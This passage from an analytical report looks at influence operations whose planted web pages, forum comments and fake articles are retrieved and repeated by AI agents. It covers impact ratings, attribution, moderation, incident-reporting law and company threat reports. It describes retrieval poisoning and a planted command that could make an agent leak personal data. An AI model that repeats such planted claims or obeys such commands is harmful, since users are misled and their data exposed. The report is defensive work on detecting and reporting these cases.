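| 2 | Several platforms or several communities, but not both | Chinese posts about US data centres |
| 3 | Several platforms and several communities | International Burke Institute, at the low end |
| 4 | Mainstream media | Iranian articles by invented journalists |
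| 5 | Prominent people who repeat it | Russian operation in Latin America |
| 6 | A policy response or a call for violence | None of these |

OpenAI rates few of the campaigns it tracks above 2, and CyberScoop reports that the 4 and 5 it gave in October were its first high-impact ratings. The Russian operatives said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR, a Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching operation it had found because a politician had responded to it publicly.

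Ratings can change when new evidence appears. OpenAI first put "Stop News" in Category 3, largely because British websites seemed to have formed partnerships with it. VIGINUM and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional, and that the operators had used technical flaws to add content without the sites' knowledge, so OpenAI lowered the rating to Category 2.

This was reasonable for a human audience, since the websites' owners had not been persuaded of anything. But it makes little difference to an agent's exposure whether the owners knew about the content, because an agent that trusted those sites could have retrieved the articles either way.

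The scale suits campaigns that try to go viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it works less well when a campaign does not need wide exposure. The paper proposes a framework that also covers conversations between people and AI, gradual integration into communities, and information inside models. A false comment on one Reddit thread would be in Category 1 even if an agent repeated it to thousands of users. The Iranian articles drew few comments or reactions, but agents could still find them.

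An agent's operator can use its logs to determine some of this directly, including how many answers the content reached, how many it changed, whether any of it entered memory, and whether the agent took irreversible actions. This information is more useful to the operator than a Breakout category, though a category may still help compare the campaign with others.

### Being sure of the manipulation but not of the culprit

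An operator can be almost certain that an answer was wrong and have no idea who was behind it. It helps to record a separate level of confidence for each finding, as in the airline case:

| Question | Evidence that could settle it | What the operator might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Was the answer wrong? | The airline's own website | Yes, almost certainly |
| Did the pages cause it? | Repeated answers with and without them | Very likely |
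| Did someone intend to deceive? | The same number listed for rival companies | Likely |
| Who did it? | Account, payment or registration records | Unknown |

The first two findings are enough to correct the answer and block the pages. Identifying the culprit matters more to police, governments and platforms, which can act against the people involved.

OpenAI's reports show how hard the last question can be, even for a company with access to the operators' accounts. The company attributed the campaign in Latin America to Russian actors without naming an agency. According to CyberScoop, the operatives had asked ChatGPT about Politology, a successor to the Wagner Group, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. That is a good lead, but people can ask about an organisation for many reasons. OpenAI thought the Iranian campaign resembled the work of a commercial firm for hire,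 but could not identify the firm.

The operators' reports are unreliable evidence of what they achieved. According to NPR, OpenAI found that the Russian operatives had claimed credit to their superiors for events they had not caused. Investigators therefore need outside confirmation, such as the Peruvian news report about the school event.

### What platforms and the law can do

Forum moderators can delete a planted comment, which removes it for every agent that reads the forum. Moderators of a supplements forum on Reddit changed their rules after learning of such attempts, but volunteers can't be expected to monitor every old thread. An operator who finds a planted comment should report it to the moderators and block its agents from reading the thread until search engines reflect the removal.

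Search and AI companies can act more widely. In September, Google and Microsoft had announced safeguards for the midterm elections, and Microsoft had acknowledged that election information "changes quickly and can be incomplete, contested, or stripped of essential context". But their tools still repeated the accusation in the Talarico video. In her article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Brandt recommends that chatbots tell users when information is limited or thinly sourced, as many search engines do. Such a warning would help even before anyone had debunked the video.

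The US law on foreign agents requires registered firms to label their material, but it puts no duty on a chatbot that quotes them.

EU sanctions go further and ban companies from distributing content from listed Russian outlets such as RT, but it is less clear when a chatbot's answer counts as distribution.

The main AI incident-reporting laws in the EU, California and New York do not cover most of these cases:

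- **The EU's AI Act** requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as those that lead to death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. A planted medical claim that killed someone might qualify, but a false restaurant recommendation would not.
- **California's SB 53** applies to developers of frontier models and is concerned with catastrophic risks and comparable dangers, such as a loss of control that injures someone. A company that merely runs an agent on such a model has no duty to report under it.
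- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect only in January 2027, and it too is aimed at large developers.

Other laws may apply to the consequences. For example, if a planted command makes an agent leak personal data, the operator may have to notify a European data protection authority within 72 hours. The operator will usually have no such duty if a false claim only changes the agent's answer.

Public incident databases accept cases that the law does not require anyone to report. The AI Incident Database groups incidents with the same causes, harms and AI system as "variants" of the first reported case, so the number of separate entries understates the number of cases. An operator can submit a variant even if it has not been reported anywhere else.

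Incident databases may still be better at recording AI as a tool than as a target. OECD's *OpenAI Blocks Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used for Disinformation Campaign* (2026), the OECD incident monitor's entry on the Burke Institute campaign, bases its label on the use of ChatGPT to generate content. Someone who writes a false Reddit comment by hand uses no AI, so a report of the incident should state that an AI agent read and repeated the comment.

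### Should AI companies report campaigns routinely?

Brandt proposes that AI companies publish regular reports on the threats they find, as social media companies have done for years. AI companies can see activity that governments and platforms may miss. Regular reports would create a public record, give journalists and researchers leads, and let other companies act. By February 2026, OpenAI had been publishing such reports for two years, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), so the proposal would matter more for companies that publish less.

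The reports discussed here are mainly about people who used ChatGPT to run campaigns. People who target agents may not need an account with an AI company, since they can publish web pages for agents to find. To cover these cases, companies would also have to report which planted pages their products had retrieved and repeated. Companies would find this more embarrassing than reporting banned accounts, which is one reason to agree on a regular reporting schedule in advance.

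One objection to publicity is that it can make a weak campaign look powerful. OpenAI tried to avoid this when it reported in June that a Chinese operation had posted about American data centres. "The debate existed already," Nimmo told reporters, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no evidence of meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity. Reporting a campaign's measured reach along with its description reduces the risk of exaggeration, although headlines may not mention that the reach was low.

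A harder problem is that AI companies would be judging political speech, sometimes on subjects in which they have a financial interest. OpenAI wants to build data centres, and in a poll cited by Axios, 32% of Americans opposed having them in their area. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI is not neutral, but also that the company's report does not claim foreign propaganda is driving the opposition. Even so, supporters of data centres could use such a report to dismiss genuine local critics.

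In a talk on OpenAI's forum, a speaker said the harm comes from a Russian who pretends to be an American and creates a false impression of consensus, not from the opinion that one candidate is better than another. This is a reasonable standard for such cases, and a company can apply it without deciding which side of a debate is right. It would cover the false identities in the data centre campaign but not the residents who shared the campaign's views.

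Outsiders still need enough evidence to check the company's conclusions. OpenAI published the "Stop News" domains, and outside researchers then showed that it had overestimated the operation's reach. If OpenAI had published only a rating, the error would have been much harder to correct.
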